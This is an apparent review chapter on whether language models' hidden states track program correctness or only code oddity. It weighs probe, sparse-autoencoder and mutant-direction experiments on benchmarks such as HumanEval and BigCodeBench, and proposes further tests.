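A probe could achieve gains like OPENIA's without any information about whether a program does what the task asked. Models learn from training what code usually looks like, and representing departures from that pattern, such as a crash or a strange line, helps them predict what comes next. In a terminal log, for example, an error message usually follows a crash. Odd programs are probably also wrong more often than ordinary ones, so a probe that detected only oddity could still choose passing programs more often than chance. On this rival view, hidden states register breakage and oddity, and a high "correctness" score mostly means that they registered neither.

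The two views have similar implications for programs that crash or look strange, but different ones for programs that run, read well and solve a slightly different problem from the one posed, like the earlier loop that summed odd numbers at odd positions. If hidden states represent only how strange code is, a probe should fail to detect that such programs are wrong.

### How well predictability separates good code from bad

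Researchers studied the link between unusual code and errors before large language models existed. They usually measure how unusual code is by its cross-entropy, or entropy for short, which is the negative of the average log-likelihood from the previous section, in bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 contributes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/64 contributes 6, so surprising code has high entropy. They call such code "unnatural".

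Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects and treated the lines that each fix deleted as buggy. They scored how unusual each line was, in bits, using a simple model of how often short sequences of tokens occur. In fixes that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines scored about 1.7 bits higher on average than other lines, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, this would give an AUC of about 0.65, enough to pick the only sound line out of four 41% of the time. Ribeiro and Devanbu's directions scored 41 to 61% when choosing among four HumanEval programs, so a measure of how unusual code is could in principle reach the bottom of that range. With fixes that deleted up to 30 lines included, the difference shrank to 0.26 standard deviations,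 or an AUC of about 0.57.

The method worked well in one of their examples, where a developer had called `setSuccess` in a file that used `trySuccess` three times. Correcting the call lowered the line's entropy from 5.96 to 1.34 bits. In another example, a developer had copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The project already contained the copied line, so the bug looked ordinary. Fixing it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits, so a detector of unusual code would have rated the fix as more suspicious than the bug.

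Large language models predict code much better than models based on token counts, but code they score as predictable can still be wrong. Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, used entropy from such models to re-rank lines that a test-based tool had already marked as suspicious. Across 395 known Java bugs, this raised the number with a faulty line in the top five from 94 to 145. Yang and colleagues still call it "specious" to equate predictability with correctness. Models learn from buggy code too, and they score one token at a time, so they may rate a subtly wrong program spread over several readable lines above a correct but dense one-liner, as CodeLlama did on the odd-number task.

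The result can also depend on how the token probabilities are combined. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compares buggy and fixed code using the average, lowest and highest token probabilities, along with several other measures. One wrong operator in a long line may hardly change the average but still have the lowest probability in the line.

### Compression and visible errors

Compression is a closely related explanation for why a model would register broken code. It comes from a 2025 experiment on SONAR, Meta's text autoencoder. SONAR's encoder turns a text into one fixed-length vector, and its decoder rebuilds the text from that vector. Participants in a research bootcamp spent a few days fitting logistic probes to these vectors.

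A probe separated working Python functions from broken ones with 96% accuracy on test data. Another distinguished grammatical sentences from jumbled ones with 93% accuracy and worked in languages it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell to 76% for separating right additions from wrong ones, and below chance for subtraction and multiplication. When the vectors came from the moves of a chess game, probes for facts about the position, such as whether White still had a queen, did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

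The experimenters suggested that valid text is easier to rebuild because it follows consistent rules. An ideal compression scheme uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so text that compresses well has low entropy. If the vector records that a function is valid, the decoder can rule out every continuation that would break the rules. Recording that a sum is correct saves space only if the decoder can add. Otherwise, "3 + 4 is 7" and "3 + 4 is 8" may be equally easy to store. The scores fit this explanation, since they were high where form revealed the answer and lower where the answer required calculation.

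However, the functions were very simple. The working ones performed tasks like printing a greeting or adding an entry to a dictionary, while the broken ones contained faults such as a division by zero or a syntax error. A classifier that looked for a zero after a division sign might have scored well too. The experiment did not include functions that ran but returned the wrong answer, and SONAR is not a code generator. A more direct test of the compression idea would check whether SONAR rebuilds valid functions more accurately than broken ones of the same length.

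*INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) used similar material for all its error tests, which makes it easier to compare obvious errors with subtle ones. Each test contained 10,000 Java methods, half of them with one small alteration, so chance accuracy was 50%. A linear probe classified each method as altered or unaltered from a single vector summarizing the whole method. The tests covered eight code models, the largest with 223 million parameters, and BERT, a language model trained on English text.

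| Alteration | BERT (%) | Best code model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Type name misspelled (`float` to `flaot`) | 89.9 | 95.9 |
| Comparison operator replaced by an assignment operator | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| Two neighbouring tokens swapped | 51.4 | 71.2 |
| One name replaced by another from the same method | 54.6 | 71.0 |
| Keyword replaced by a random keyword | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| Keyword replaced by one of the same kind (`double` to `int`) | 61.5 | 65.0 |

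The probes did best on misspelled types, where the altered word alone reveals the error. BERT scored almost 90% on these with no special training on code. Replacing one name with another is closer to a real bug, because the method may still compile. The best model reached 71% on these replacements, but four of the eight models scored below 60%. Replacing a keyword with a compatible one may not make the method wrong, since some calculations give the same answer with `int` as with `double`. A perfect score on that test may therefore be impossible.

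The results for swapped tokens are a problem for the simplest version of the rival view. Swapping neighbouring tokens, as in `int = foo 4`, usually breaks the code completely, yet six of the eight models scored below 55%. They may have registered the fault somewhere that the summary vector did not capture. CodeBERT did best on this test, and part of its training was to detect odd tokens, specifically those that a simpler model had substituted.

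None of these tests included a description of what the method was supposed to do, so they can't show whether a model compares a program with its specification. Karmakar and Robbes also left out decoder-only models, the type used in most current code generators, because those models had performed poorly in their probes.

### An error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger but now old model, in experiments that Anthropic, its developer, first published in 2024. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's hidden states, and one of roughly a million features in the smallest autoencoder was active on errors in code.

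The first test used a Python function that adds two numbers but misspells the variable `right` as `rihgt`. The feature was active on the misspelled name and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid input in function calls. It did not respond to typos in English prose, so it does not detect misspellings in general.

The researchers then changed the feature's strength while the model was running. When they set it to a high value on code without a bug, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. After they added a prompt for a new line of code, the same negative value made the model rewrite the code correctly, although this result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

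These interventions show that the feature affected the model's output, which a probe cannot show. But most of the reported errors would crash a program or make it reject its input, and recognising them does not require knowing what the user asked for. This fits the view that models register broken code, but a single sparse-autoencoder feature cannot establish that corruption and correctness are separate scales.

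The label "code error" may also be too narrow or too broad. Templeton and colleagues say they have not shown that the feature covers all errors, and they suspect that many other features represent different kinds. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, and the error feature might likewise respond weakly to much error-free code. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the original interventions as "qualitative", so they demonstrate an effect without measuring its reliability. Later work found "error alarm" features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

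### Bugs that look like ordinary code

If models register only oddity, they should have the most trouble recognizing bugs that resemble the code people normally write. Models often write such bugs. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects. Each model received the code before each faulty line and wrote the next line, which the study compared with both the buggy line and its repair.

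On average, 151 completions per model were closer to the repair and 149 to the bug, while the rest were unlike either. Across all seven models, 495 completions matched the repair exactly and 415 matched the bug exactly. GPT-4o reproduced 151 repairs and 152 bugs. In one example, GPT-3.5 repeated a historical mistake by taking the path for `iterator2` from the object `p1` instead of `p2`. The faulty line is valid Java and is ordinary apart from the wrong object.

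Some of these matches probably come from memory, since a project's history contains both the bug and its repair. The comparison also measured text similarity without running the code. Ten volunteers who sorted a sample of completions agreed with the automatic categories in 251 of 300 cases.

Guo and colleagues' results show that a fluent continuation can easily be a bug. They don't show what the hidden states contained, because a model can predict a faulty line and still register that it is faulty. Testing whether the model registers the fault requires a probe on real bugs.

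### What classifiers find in real Java bugs

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, trained classifiers on pairs of buggy and patched functions, using hidden states from GPT-2 Small, an early general-purpose model, and Gemma 2B. They used 488 pairs from Defects4J, 90 from a collection of bugs fixed in 2023, and 162 from a Java version of HumanEval with inserted bugs.

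Existing sparse autoencoders converted each hidden state into between 16,000 and 25,000 features. The researchers kept the features that changed most between the two versions of a function, measured by

Δⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ |cⱼ(buggyᵢ) − cⱼ(patchedᵢ)|

where cⱼ is the activation of feature j and N is the number of pairs. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each function as buggy or patched. Because the formula ignores the sign of each change, a feature can rank highly even if it rises in half of the buggy functions and falls in the other half. Any consistent link with bugs has to come from the random forest.

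The best F1 scores were 0.89 on the 2023 bugs, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on HumanEval. Melo and colleagues report that their method beat three fine-tuned language models (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT) and classifiers based on word frequencies. But half of the functions were buggy, so flagging every function would score 0.67, and no method scored higher than that on HumanEval. The 0.89 is more impressive, but it was measured on a fifth of 90 pairs, or only about 36 functions.

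Surprisingly, Melo and colleagues' classifiers did better on Defects4J than on the Java version of HumanEval. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), four models asked to identify the faulty lines showed the opposite pattern, doing much worse on Defects4J. Finding a line and classifying a function are different tasks, but the reversal suggests that the classifiers may have used something other than what helps a model recognise a fault when reading code. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect superficial patterns, because other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders can produce equally interpretable features from a network with random weights.

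### Bugs that only meaning reveals

Defenders of a correctness signal can reply that a reader can spot some bugs in these collections only by following what the program does. One of Melo and colleagues' examples builds the address of a database. The buggy version adds a slash before checking whether there is a database name, so the address can end in a stray slash. The patch adds the slash only when there is a name. Both versions are tidy Java, and a reader has to work out the address to see the problem. If a classifier reliably caught bugs like this, the oddity of the code would be a poor explanation for its success.

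The published scores don't show whether the classifiers caught this type of bug, because an F1 score combines easy and hard cases. Melo and colleagues point to a GPT-2 feature that was strongly active around the operations that join the parts of the address. The patched version joins them too, so the feature may respond to joining text in general.

OPENIA provides better evidence that models register more than broken code, since it detected wrong answers about as well as type errors. However, unusual code or task difficulty could still explain that result.

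Claude 3 Sonnet also had a feature for addition whose activity depended on what a function did. It was active on the name `bar` when `bar` added numbers, and inactive when `bar` multiplied them. It was also active for a function that performed addition only by calling another function. To judge whether code is correct, a model must represent what the code does, represent what the task requires, and compare the two. The addition feature is evidence only of the first.

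The selection results in the previous section also do not fit well with a signal that only measures how unusual the code is. On BigCodeBench, directions in the models' hidden states found the reference solution far more often than likelihood did. A signal that only tracked how improbable the model found the code would have done as badly as likelihood, unless the direction had learned to treat unfamiliar code as correct. That is possible because the reference solutions and the other candidates differed in authorship. When Qwen ranked its own HumanEval programs, however, likelihood did nearly as well as the direction, so predictability could account for most of the gain over random choice.

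Mutants allow a more direct test of the oddity explanation. If a direction fitted to separate mutants from their originals detects only how odd the edited line looks, it should be much worse at recognising failed attempts that a model wrote fluently from the start.

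## Whether a direction learned from corrupted code can judge independent attempts

Ribeiro and colleagues ran this test on the four models and two benchmarks of the 2025 study. They fitted directions on reference solutions paired with mutants, then used each direction to pick the reference from a set that also contained three failed attempts. Before this test, they measured how much the ordinary direction, fitted on references and failed attempts, depends on the extraction method. Without that measurement, a low score for the mutant direction might only mean that they had read the wrong token or used the wrong prompt.

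### How much depends on the recipe

The researchers varied the construction method (PCA or mean difference), the read-out location (the last token or the average over the program) and the source of the fitting data (the test benchmark itself, MBPP+ or simple synthetic tasks). They also varied the prompt. A neutral prompt contains only the task and the program, and a concept prompt adds a request to consider the amount of correctness in the code. A function prompt tells the model to write a correct or an incorrect implementation, so it gives the answer away and can only serve for fitting. With three prompts for fitting, two for testing, two benchmarks and four models, this makes

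2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations.

| Selection accuracy (%, chance 25%) | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, neutral prompts, average over the program | 71–77 | 50–64 |
| Mean difference, neutral prompts, last token | 48–54 | 65–75 |
| Mean of all configurations fitted on the same benchmark | 52 | 50 |
| Mean of all configurations fitted on MBPP+ | 35 | 43 |
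| Mean of all configurations fitted on synthetic tasks | 22 | 42 |

The first two rows give the range across the four models. Mean difference did better than PCA on both benchmarks, but for every other choice the better option changed. For the read-out location, averaging over the program did better by more than 20 points on BigCodeBench but worse on HumanEval.

Even the prompt's format seems to matter. The 2025 study's recipe scored 50 to 56% on BigCodeBench. Ribeiro and colleagues say they reproduced the published accuracies, but for the sweep they replaced the plain text prompts with structured ones, such as each model's chat format. With structured prompts, the same recipe scored 40 to 43%, about 12 points lower on average.

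To compare the choices, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in accuracy each one accounts for:

η² = variation between the settings of a choice / total variation

On BigCodeBench, the choice of programs used to fit a direction accounted for 75% of the variation in its accuracy, the extraction method for 16% and the model for 9%. The choice between fitting on mutants and fitting on failed attempts therefore matters more there than on HumanEval, where the method accounted for 42%, the model for 40% and the data for 18%.

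Scores varied widely around the averages. On BigCodeBench, some directions fitted on synthetic tasks picked the reference 9.5% of the time, far below chance. On HumanEval, mean-difference directions read at the last token with neutral prompts reached 60 to 71% after fitting on synthetic tasks. Authorship cannot explain these scores, because one model wrote the whole synthetic set. They are good evidence of a correctness signal for HumanEval tasks. The same settings also did well when the directions were fitted on HumanEval itself, so a researcher could have chosen them in advance.

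Memorised reference solutions could also produce high scores, because HumanEval has been public for years. But memorised solutions should also have a high likelihood, and in Ribeiro and Devanbu's experiments likelihood was not far from chance on HumanEval. On BigCodeBench, the directions with the same settings scored 23 to 32%, which is close to chance.

### Building the mutants

The second experiment uses the same extraction method but different incorrect programs. A generator parses each reference solution, works out the types of its values, and applies one of 20 small edits.

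| Group | Number of operators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and comparison | 6 | `a + b` to `a - b`; `a == b` to `a != b`; `x` to `-x` |
| Variables and constants | 5 | `x = 5` to `x = 6`; `a = b` to `a = c`; `return x` to `return 0` |
| Control flow and logic | 9 | `a and b` to `a or b`; `if a:` to `if True:`; deleting a statement |

The generator produced mutants for 1,135 BigCodeBench tasks and 143 HumanEval tasks. After the researchers discarded the mutants that still passed the tests, 27,928 remained for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

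The most common edit on BigCodeBench was deleting a statement, at about 31% of the mutants, while on HumanEval it was changing a constant, at about 27%. The generator's type check does not prevent every crash. For example, deleting `x = 1` leaves a later use of `x` undefined. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how many of their mutants crash and how many run and return a wrong answer.

A direction fitted on such pairs could still depend on surface details, such as the names and layout of the reference solutions. As a control, the researchers prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to rewrite each mutant without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables or restructuring the code. They ran each rewrite and discarded the many that did not fail in the same way as the original mutant. This left 9,585 rewrites across 593 BigCodeBench tasks and 1,262 across 66 HumanEval tasks.

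For fitting, the researchers drew one mutant per task, with common edits more likely to appear. They used 10% of the tasks for fitting, 10% for choosing the layer and 80% for testing, and repeated this ten times.

### Accurate on mutants, below chance on attempts

One test used the mutant directions to score a reference solution and a mutant from tasks outside the fitting data, where chance is about 50%. The other used them to choose among the benchmark's four candidates, where chance is 25%. All figures use mean difference and are averaged over the four models, both read-out locations and all the prompts.

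| Direction fitted on | Reference against held-out mutant (%, chance 50%) | Reference among four candidates (%, chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench failed attempts | not tested | 56.7 |
| BigCodeBench mutants | 83.3 | 19.6 |
| HumanEval failed attempts | not tested | 52.8 |
| HumanEval mutants | 71.6 | 47.6 |

On BigCodeBench, the direction that best separated reference solutions from mutants did not help choose among candidates. It did worse than directions fitted on MBPP+ (35.2%) or on synthetic tasks (21.5%), even though it was fitted on data from BigCodeBench itself. On HumanEval, it scored only about five points below the ordinary direction.

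Because the chance levels differ, measuring how much of the signal carried over requires a calculation. If a direction ranked the reference above each failed attempt as often as it ranked it above a mutant, each attempt on BigCodeBench would outrank the reference 16.7% of the time. At least one of the three attempts would then outrank the reference on no more than about half of the tasks, so the reference would come first on at least about half. If the scores were also independent and followed bell curves of equal width, the reference would come first about 66% of the time. On HumanEval, the same calculation gives about 49%, and the measured figure is 47.6%.

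The results for individual models follow the same pattern. The "expected" values in this table come from the bell-curve calculation, which Ribeiro and colleagues do not make.

| Model | BigCodeBench: held-out mutants (%) | Expected selection | Measured selection | HumanEval: held-out mutants (%) | Expected selection | Measured selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 81.2 | 63 | 17.5 | 63.0 | 38 | 39.3 |
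| Qwen | 89.4 | 77 | 18.3 | 84.2 | 68 | 60.7 |
| CodeLlama | 78.2 | 58 | 20.1 | 64.2 | 40 | 37.8 |
| OpenCoder | 84.4 | 68 | 22.7 | 75.0 | 54 | 52.5 |

For three of the models, the HumanEval directions detected failed attempts about as well as mutants, and Qwen's was only seven points worse on failed attempts. The calculation is rough because a reference and its mutant share most of their text, so their scores are probably not independent. But it suggests that the 47.6% on HumanEval reflects a weak signal that transferred almost completely. The signal on BigCodeBench was stronger but did not transfer at all.

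The BigCodeBench score is also too far below 25% to be bad luck. Choosing at random over the benchmark's 457 selection tasks would give a standard deviation of about two points, so 19.6% is more than two and a half standard deviations below chance. All four models also scored below 25%. The direction must measure some property that is slightly more common in the failed attempts than in the references.

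The failure does not come from how the researchers built the direction. With PCA instead of mean difference, selection accuracy on BigCodeBench was 20.0%. Fitting on every available mutant rather than one per task raised accuracy on held-out mutants from 83.3% to 85.9%, but left selection accuracy at 19.1%. Adding the rewritten mutants to the fitting data gave selection accuracies of 19.0% on BigCodeBench and 48.5% on HumanEval, almost the same as before.

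A Qwen model wrote the rewrites, and one of the four models studied was a smaller Qwen model. The smaller model did slightly worse with the rewrites than without them in every selection test, so there was no sign that their familiar style helped it.

The researchers also fitted directions on one benchmark's mutants and tested them on the other's candidates. Fitting on BigCodeBench and testing on HumanEval gave 29.8%, and the reverse gave 22.2%. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that BigCodeBench's harder tasks may produce a better direction, but these figures are weak evidence for that. Random choice on HumanEval scored about 30% in the 2025 study, so neither direction clearly beat chance.

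Fitting the direction on one benchmark's mutants and testing it on the other's mutants would have been more informative, but the paper does not report this test. If the direction failed even there, the problem would be the change of benchmark rather than the change from mutants to failed attempts.

### How much the choice of layer explains

In the main experiment, the researchers read each mutant direction at the layer where it best separated references from mutants. That layer may not be the best for judging independent attempts. Selection accuracy on BigCodeBench rose from 19.6% to 32.9% when they instead chose the layer using a separate sample of that benchmark's candidates.

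This accounts for 13 of the 37 points between the mutant direction and the ordinary one. Most of the gap remains even at whichever layer did best on the test data, where the mutant direction reached 36.8% and the ordinary direction 61.6%. On HumanEval, choosing the layer on the benchmark's candidates barely helped (48.6% against 47.6%), and the best-layer figures were 57.3% for the mutant direction and 61.7% for the ordinary one.

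The 32.9% may overstate how well the mutant direction detects correctness. The sample used to choose the layer contained both references and model-written attempts, so it would favour any layer where the direction happened to separate the benchmark's style from the models' style. The 36.8% is an even more optimistic estimate because it comes from choosing the layer on the test data.

### Three explanations for the BigCodeBench result

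Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a slightly altered copy of itself is different from judging whether an independent program is correct. The rewrites support this reading because they changed the surface of the mutants but did not affect selection accuracy. The high accuracy on held-out mutants also shows that the mutants were not too disordered to learn a direction from.

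If this is right, models represent corruption separately from a lack of correctness. But that is hard to reconcile with the HumanEval results, where the same models, editing rules and method produced directions that detected failed attempts about as well as they detected mutants. If the two properties were different in general, the directions should have transferred poorly to failed attempts on both benchmarks.

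The study also measured each direction only by its accuracy. A more direct check would compare the two directions themselves through the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

where v₁ is the direction fitted on mutants and v₂ the one fitted on failed attempts at the same layer. A cosine near 1 would mean that the two directions are practically the same, and one near 0 that they are unrelated. A low cosine would not settle the matter, however, because a mean difference includes every incidental difference between the two groups, and the two directions could share a small component that tracks correctness. Another missing test runs the other way, fitting a direction on failed attempts and using it to recognise mutants.

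Alternatively, the mutants may be unrealistic, which Ribeiro and colleagues list as a threat to their conclusion. This could explain the difference between the benchmarks if the edits on HumanEval are more like real mistakes.

There is some reason to think that the errors in independent attempts resemble those in corrupted code. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) sorts language models' mistakes into 13 types by meaning and 14 by syntax. It classes the failed attempt at the odd-number task as a loop error, because the loop starts at position 1 instead of 0. Changing a single constant, the most common edit among the HumanEval mutants, would produce the same fault in a correct version of that loop.

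BigCodeBench tasks call external libraries, and three strong models had all failed the tasks in the selection test. Their code may often fail because it solves a different problem from the one requested or relies on behavior that a library function doesn't have. Deleting a statement, the most common edit on that benchmark, poorly imitates either kind of error. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has reported how often each type of failure occurs.

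The third explanation, an inference that the study did not test, is that the mutant direction largely tracks how ordinary code looks, because mutation makes programs look odd. The models assigned higher likelihood to BigCodeBench's failed attempts than to its references, which suggests that the failed attempts looked more ordinary. Such a direction would therefore rank the failed attempts above the references and score below chance, as the mutant direction did. The other two explanations predict a score close to chance rather than below it.

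Naturalness alone cannot explain these results. A direction that measured only naturalness should have scored near 5% on BigCodeBench, as likelihood did, instead of 19.6%. On HumanEval it should have scored between 21 and 37%, but the mutant directions scored 38 to 61%. The results fit better if the direction carries some information about correctness and some about naturalness. The naturalness information would do little harm on HumanEval but would outweigh the correctness information on BigCodeBench.

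The rewritten mutants are some evidence against this explanation. A large language model wrote them, so they should read more naturally than the raw mutants, and adding them to the wrong programs should have weakened the link between correctness and naturalness. If the explanation were right, selection accuracy on BigCodeBench should then have risen, but it stayed at 19%. The control was weak, however, because the rewrites covered only about half of the mutated BigCodeBench tasks and were all still derived from the reference solutions. Length is another possible cause. Deleting statements makes wrong programs shorter, which could lead the direction to favour longer ones, but the study does not report whether the failed attempts were longer than the references.

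An experiment by Miglani and colleagues indicates roughly how much of a probe's accuracy on mutants comes from oddness. They made small edits to reference solutions, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and compared edited programs that failed the tests with programs that had the same kind of edit but still passed. Because both groups contain altered code, oddness alone should not separate them. On DiffuCoder, a diffusion model with about 7 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUC of 0.670 on 392 MBPP+ mutants and 0.692 on 334 HumanEval+ mutants. Similar tests gave AUCs of 0.73 for Stable-DiffCoder and 0.80 for LLaDA-flash, which has 102 billion parameters.

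Within one task, AUC is equivalent to pairwise accuracy, so these results are the same kind of measure as the 72% and 83% for held-out mutants. DiffuCoder's figures are lower, as we would expect if oddness had contributed to the higher ones, but the models, benchmarks and probes differ, so we can't tell how much it contributed from this comparison. DiffuCoder's results do show that a signal remains when both programs have been edited. Miglani and colleagues do not report whether a probe fitted on these mutants can judge independent attempts.

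### Injected bugs and real bugs

Work on bug detectors makes the second explanation, unrealistic mutants, plausible. Real bugs with known fixes are scarce, so researchers have long trained detectors on artificial bugs inserted into correct code. These detectors often perform very well on artificial bugs but much worse on real ones.

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, measured the loss while keeping the type of bug the same. They trained a classifier based on CuBERT, a language model for code, to detect where a programmer had used the wrong variable. The training set was made from correct Python functions, half of which they corrupted by swapping in a randomly chosen variable. The classifier was nearly perfect on new artificial bugs of this kind, but on real wrong-variable bugs from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%.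 A graph neural network lost a similar amount.

A mutation operator that replaces one variable with another can make the same type of mistake as a programmer but produce unrealistic examples of it, because a programmer is more likely to confuse two variables with similar roles than two chosen at random.

He and colleagues' remedy was to train the detectors first on around 150,000 artificial bugs of each type and then on a few hundred real ones, mixed with many correct functions. Leaving out either phase made the detectors worse. Training on artificial bugs must therefore have helped them detect real ones, which would be surprising if corruption and incorrectness had nothing in common.

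*DeepMutants* (2021) reports that detectors perform best on the kind of mutant they were trained on. It also reports that training on mutants designed to fit the surrounding code improved detection of real bugs by 5.82% over training on simpler mutants. According to *RXSynth* (2026), earlier experiments found that training on a selection of artificial bugs that resemble real ones can work better than training on a larger, unselected set, and that using the full set can even reduce performance.

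Models trained on real bugs also did worse on artificial bugs than models trained on artificial ones in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023). The study suggests this could be because the real bugs came from different projects or because they were different in nature. Many of these comparisons have the same ambiguity, because real and artificial bugs seldom come from the same code.

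Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, compared real and artificial bugs on the same 42 designs in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Twelve language models read a specification and one module and judged whether the module was correct. The real bugs were mostly failed attempts by language models, and the artificial ones were mutants with a single changed operator. Out of 504 judgements of each kind, the models missed 28 real bugs and 9 mutants, and ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to detect because they change one visible token, whereas a bug written by a model is in code that was generated to look right.

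This comparison is the closest to the one between mutants and failed attempts. But the models caught over 94% of both kinds of bug, so the two differed only slightly in difficulty, whereas the mutant direction failed completely on BigCodeBench. Verdicts are also a different kind of evidence from hidden states, because a model may use the same internal signal for both kinds of bug, with a weaker signal for one of them.

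Two other comparisons report larger differences that are harder to interpret. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that the F1 of language models reviewing code changes fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when only real samples were counted. The artificial bugs were local, with a median of five lines, and each sample had a single clear fault. The drop cannot be attributed to the nature of the bugs alone, because F1 depends on how common faults are and real changes can be much larger.

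*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared bugs that a coding agent introduced on purpose with bugs that it caused by accident while adding a feature. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 54.6% of the deliberate bugs and 41.4% of the accidental ones. But adding a feature meant changing about ten times as much code, which would make any bug harder to find. The same model fixed 63.5% of bugs taken from human edits, so real bugs are not always harder to fix than artificial ones.

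Mutation researchers have ways to measure realism that the hidden-state study could borrow. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses several, including whether the tests that expose a real bug also expose the mutant. Another is the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the set of tests that the mutant fails, M, with the set that the real bug fails, B:

O = |M ∩ B| / √(|M| · |B|)

The coefficient is 1 when two programs fail exactly the same tests and 0 when they share no failed tests. For each task, a researcher could keep only the mutants that have a high coefficient when compared with the failed attempts, and fit a new direction on them. If selection accuracy rose with the coefficient, the original mutants were probably unrealistic. The measure would be coarse on BigCodeBench, which averages fewer than six tests per task.

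### An experiment that would decide

Two changes to the study would distinguish between the explanations. The first is to use the mutant direction to pick the one passing program out of four that a single model wrote for the same task. This would remove the contrast between the benchmark's style and the models' style. Small models rarely solve these BigCodeBench tasks, so the test would need a stronger model or easier tasks.

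The second is to replace the mutants with small, naturally occurring faults. *SemGuard* (2025) describes suitable data. It pairs a wrong and a right submission by the same user to the same problem, keeps only nearly identical pairs, and leaves out programs that fail to run. Most of these pairs differ by one local fault, as a reference and its mutant do, but the fault is a mistake a person made while trying to solve the problem.

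A direction could also be learned by comparing a model's own failed attempts with their successful repairs. The faults in those attempts would be closer to the faults in the benchmark than deliberate corruptions are. Di Cicco tried this, but the model repaired too few programs to estimate a direction.

| Explanation | Mutant direction, choosing among one model's programs | Natural-fault direction, choosing among one model's programs |
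|---|---|---|
| Altered copies and independent attempts involve different properties | Near 25% | Near 25% |
| The mutants are unrealistic | Near 25% | Well above 25% |
| The mutant direction mixes correctness with naturalness | Well above 25% | Well above 25% |

Both tests would need likelihood as a baseline, because programs that pass also tend to have higher probability under the model that wrote them. In the experiments by Miglani and colleagues, the log-probability of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs separated passing from failing attempts with an AUC of 0.703, slightly better than the probe's 0.677. A mutant direction would have to clearly outperform likelihood to show that it carries information about correctness and isn't just measuring naturalness.

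## Whether the signal reflects the program or the difficulty of the task

The experiments just proposed would compare several programs for the same task. Many published scores instead come from comparing programs across tasks, and a probe can do well on that comparison without any information about the programs themselves. The clearest examples are probes that use a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any code.

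A probe that reads only the prompt cannot detect a fault in a particular program. A model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it may write a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. The probe gives both attempts the same score because they share a prompt. Even when a model always picks its most probable token, and so writes only one program per task, the score is still a prediction made before the model writes the program.

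The forecast could depend on difficulty, because some tasks are too hard for most people and most models. It could depend on familiarity, because a model is more likely to solve a task that resembles many in its training data. Or the model may estimate something like its own chance of success, which would reflect its particular strengths and weaknesses. None of these would show that the model represents correct and corrupted code separately.

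### A forecast from the prompt alone

Di Cicco tested a probe of this kind on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The model wrote one program per task, and 40.1% passed. Di Cicco trained a logistic probe to predict whether each program would pass, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probe's AUC averaged 0.881 over 50 rounds of nested cross-validation, each using 80% of the tasks for training and 20% for testing.

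The paper's margin of ±0.008 covers only the random variation in how the same 444 tasks were divided. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives about ±0.035 for a new sample of 444 tasks.

The probe might have been using prompt length, which alone gives an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco tested this with residualization, which removes from every entry of the hidden state the part that prompt length can predict. For each of the 2,560 entries, the procedure fits a straight line to the training tasks, with the number of prompt tokens n as the only input. It then subtracts the line's prediction from the entry's actual value:

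r = h − (α + β · n)

where h is the value of the entry, and α and β are the intercept and slope of its line. Suppose an entry averages 2 for prompts of 300 tokens and rises by 0.01 with each extra token. The line predicts 4 for a prompt of 500 tokens, so if the actual value is 4.5, residualization keeps 0.5. The same lines, fitted only on training tasks, also correct the test tasks. A new probe then learns from the remainders.

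The new probe reached an AUC of 0.842. A random forest, a gradient boosting model and a small neural network given only prompt length did no better than the simple baseline, so a more complicated effect of length is unlikely to explain the probe's score.

However, the drop from 0.881 to 0.842 does not measure how much of the signal came from length. If harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, subtracting length also removes some information about difficulty. Any information about difficulty that is unrelated to length stays in the hidden state. Di Cicco's sample includes easy, medium and hard tasks, but the analysis controlled only for length.

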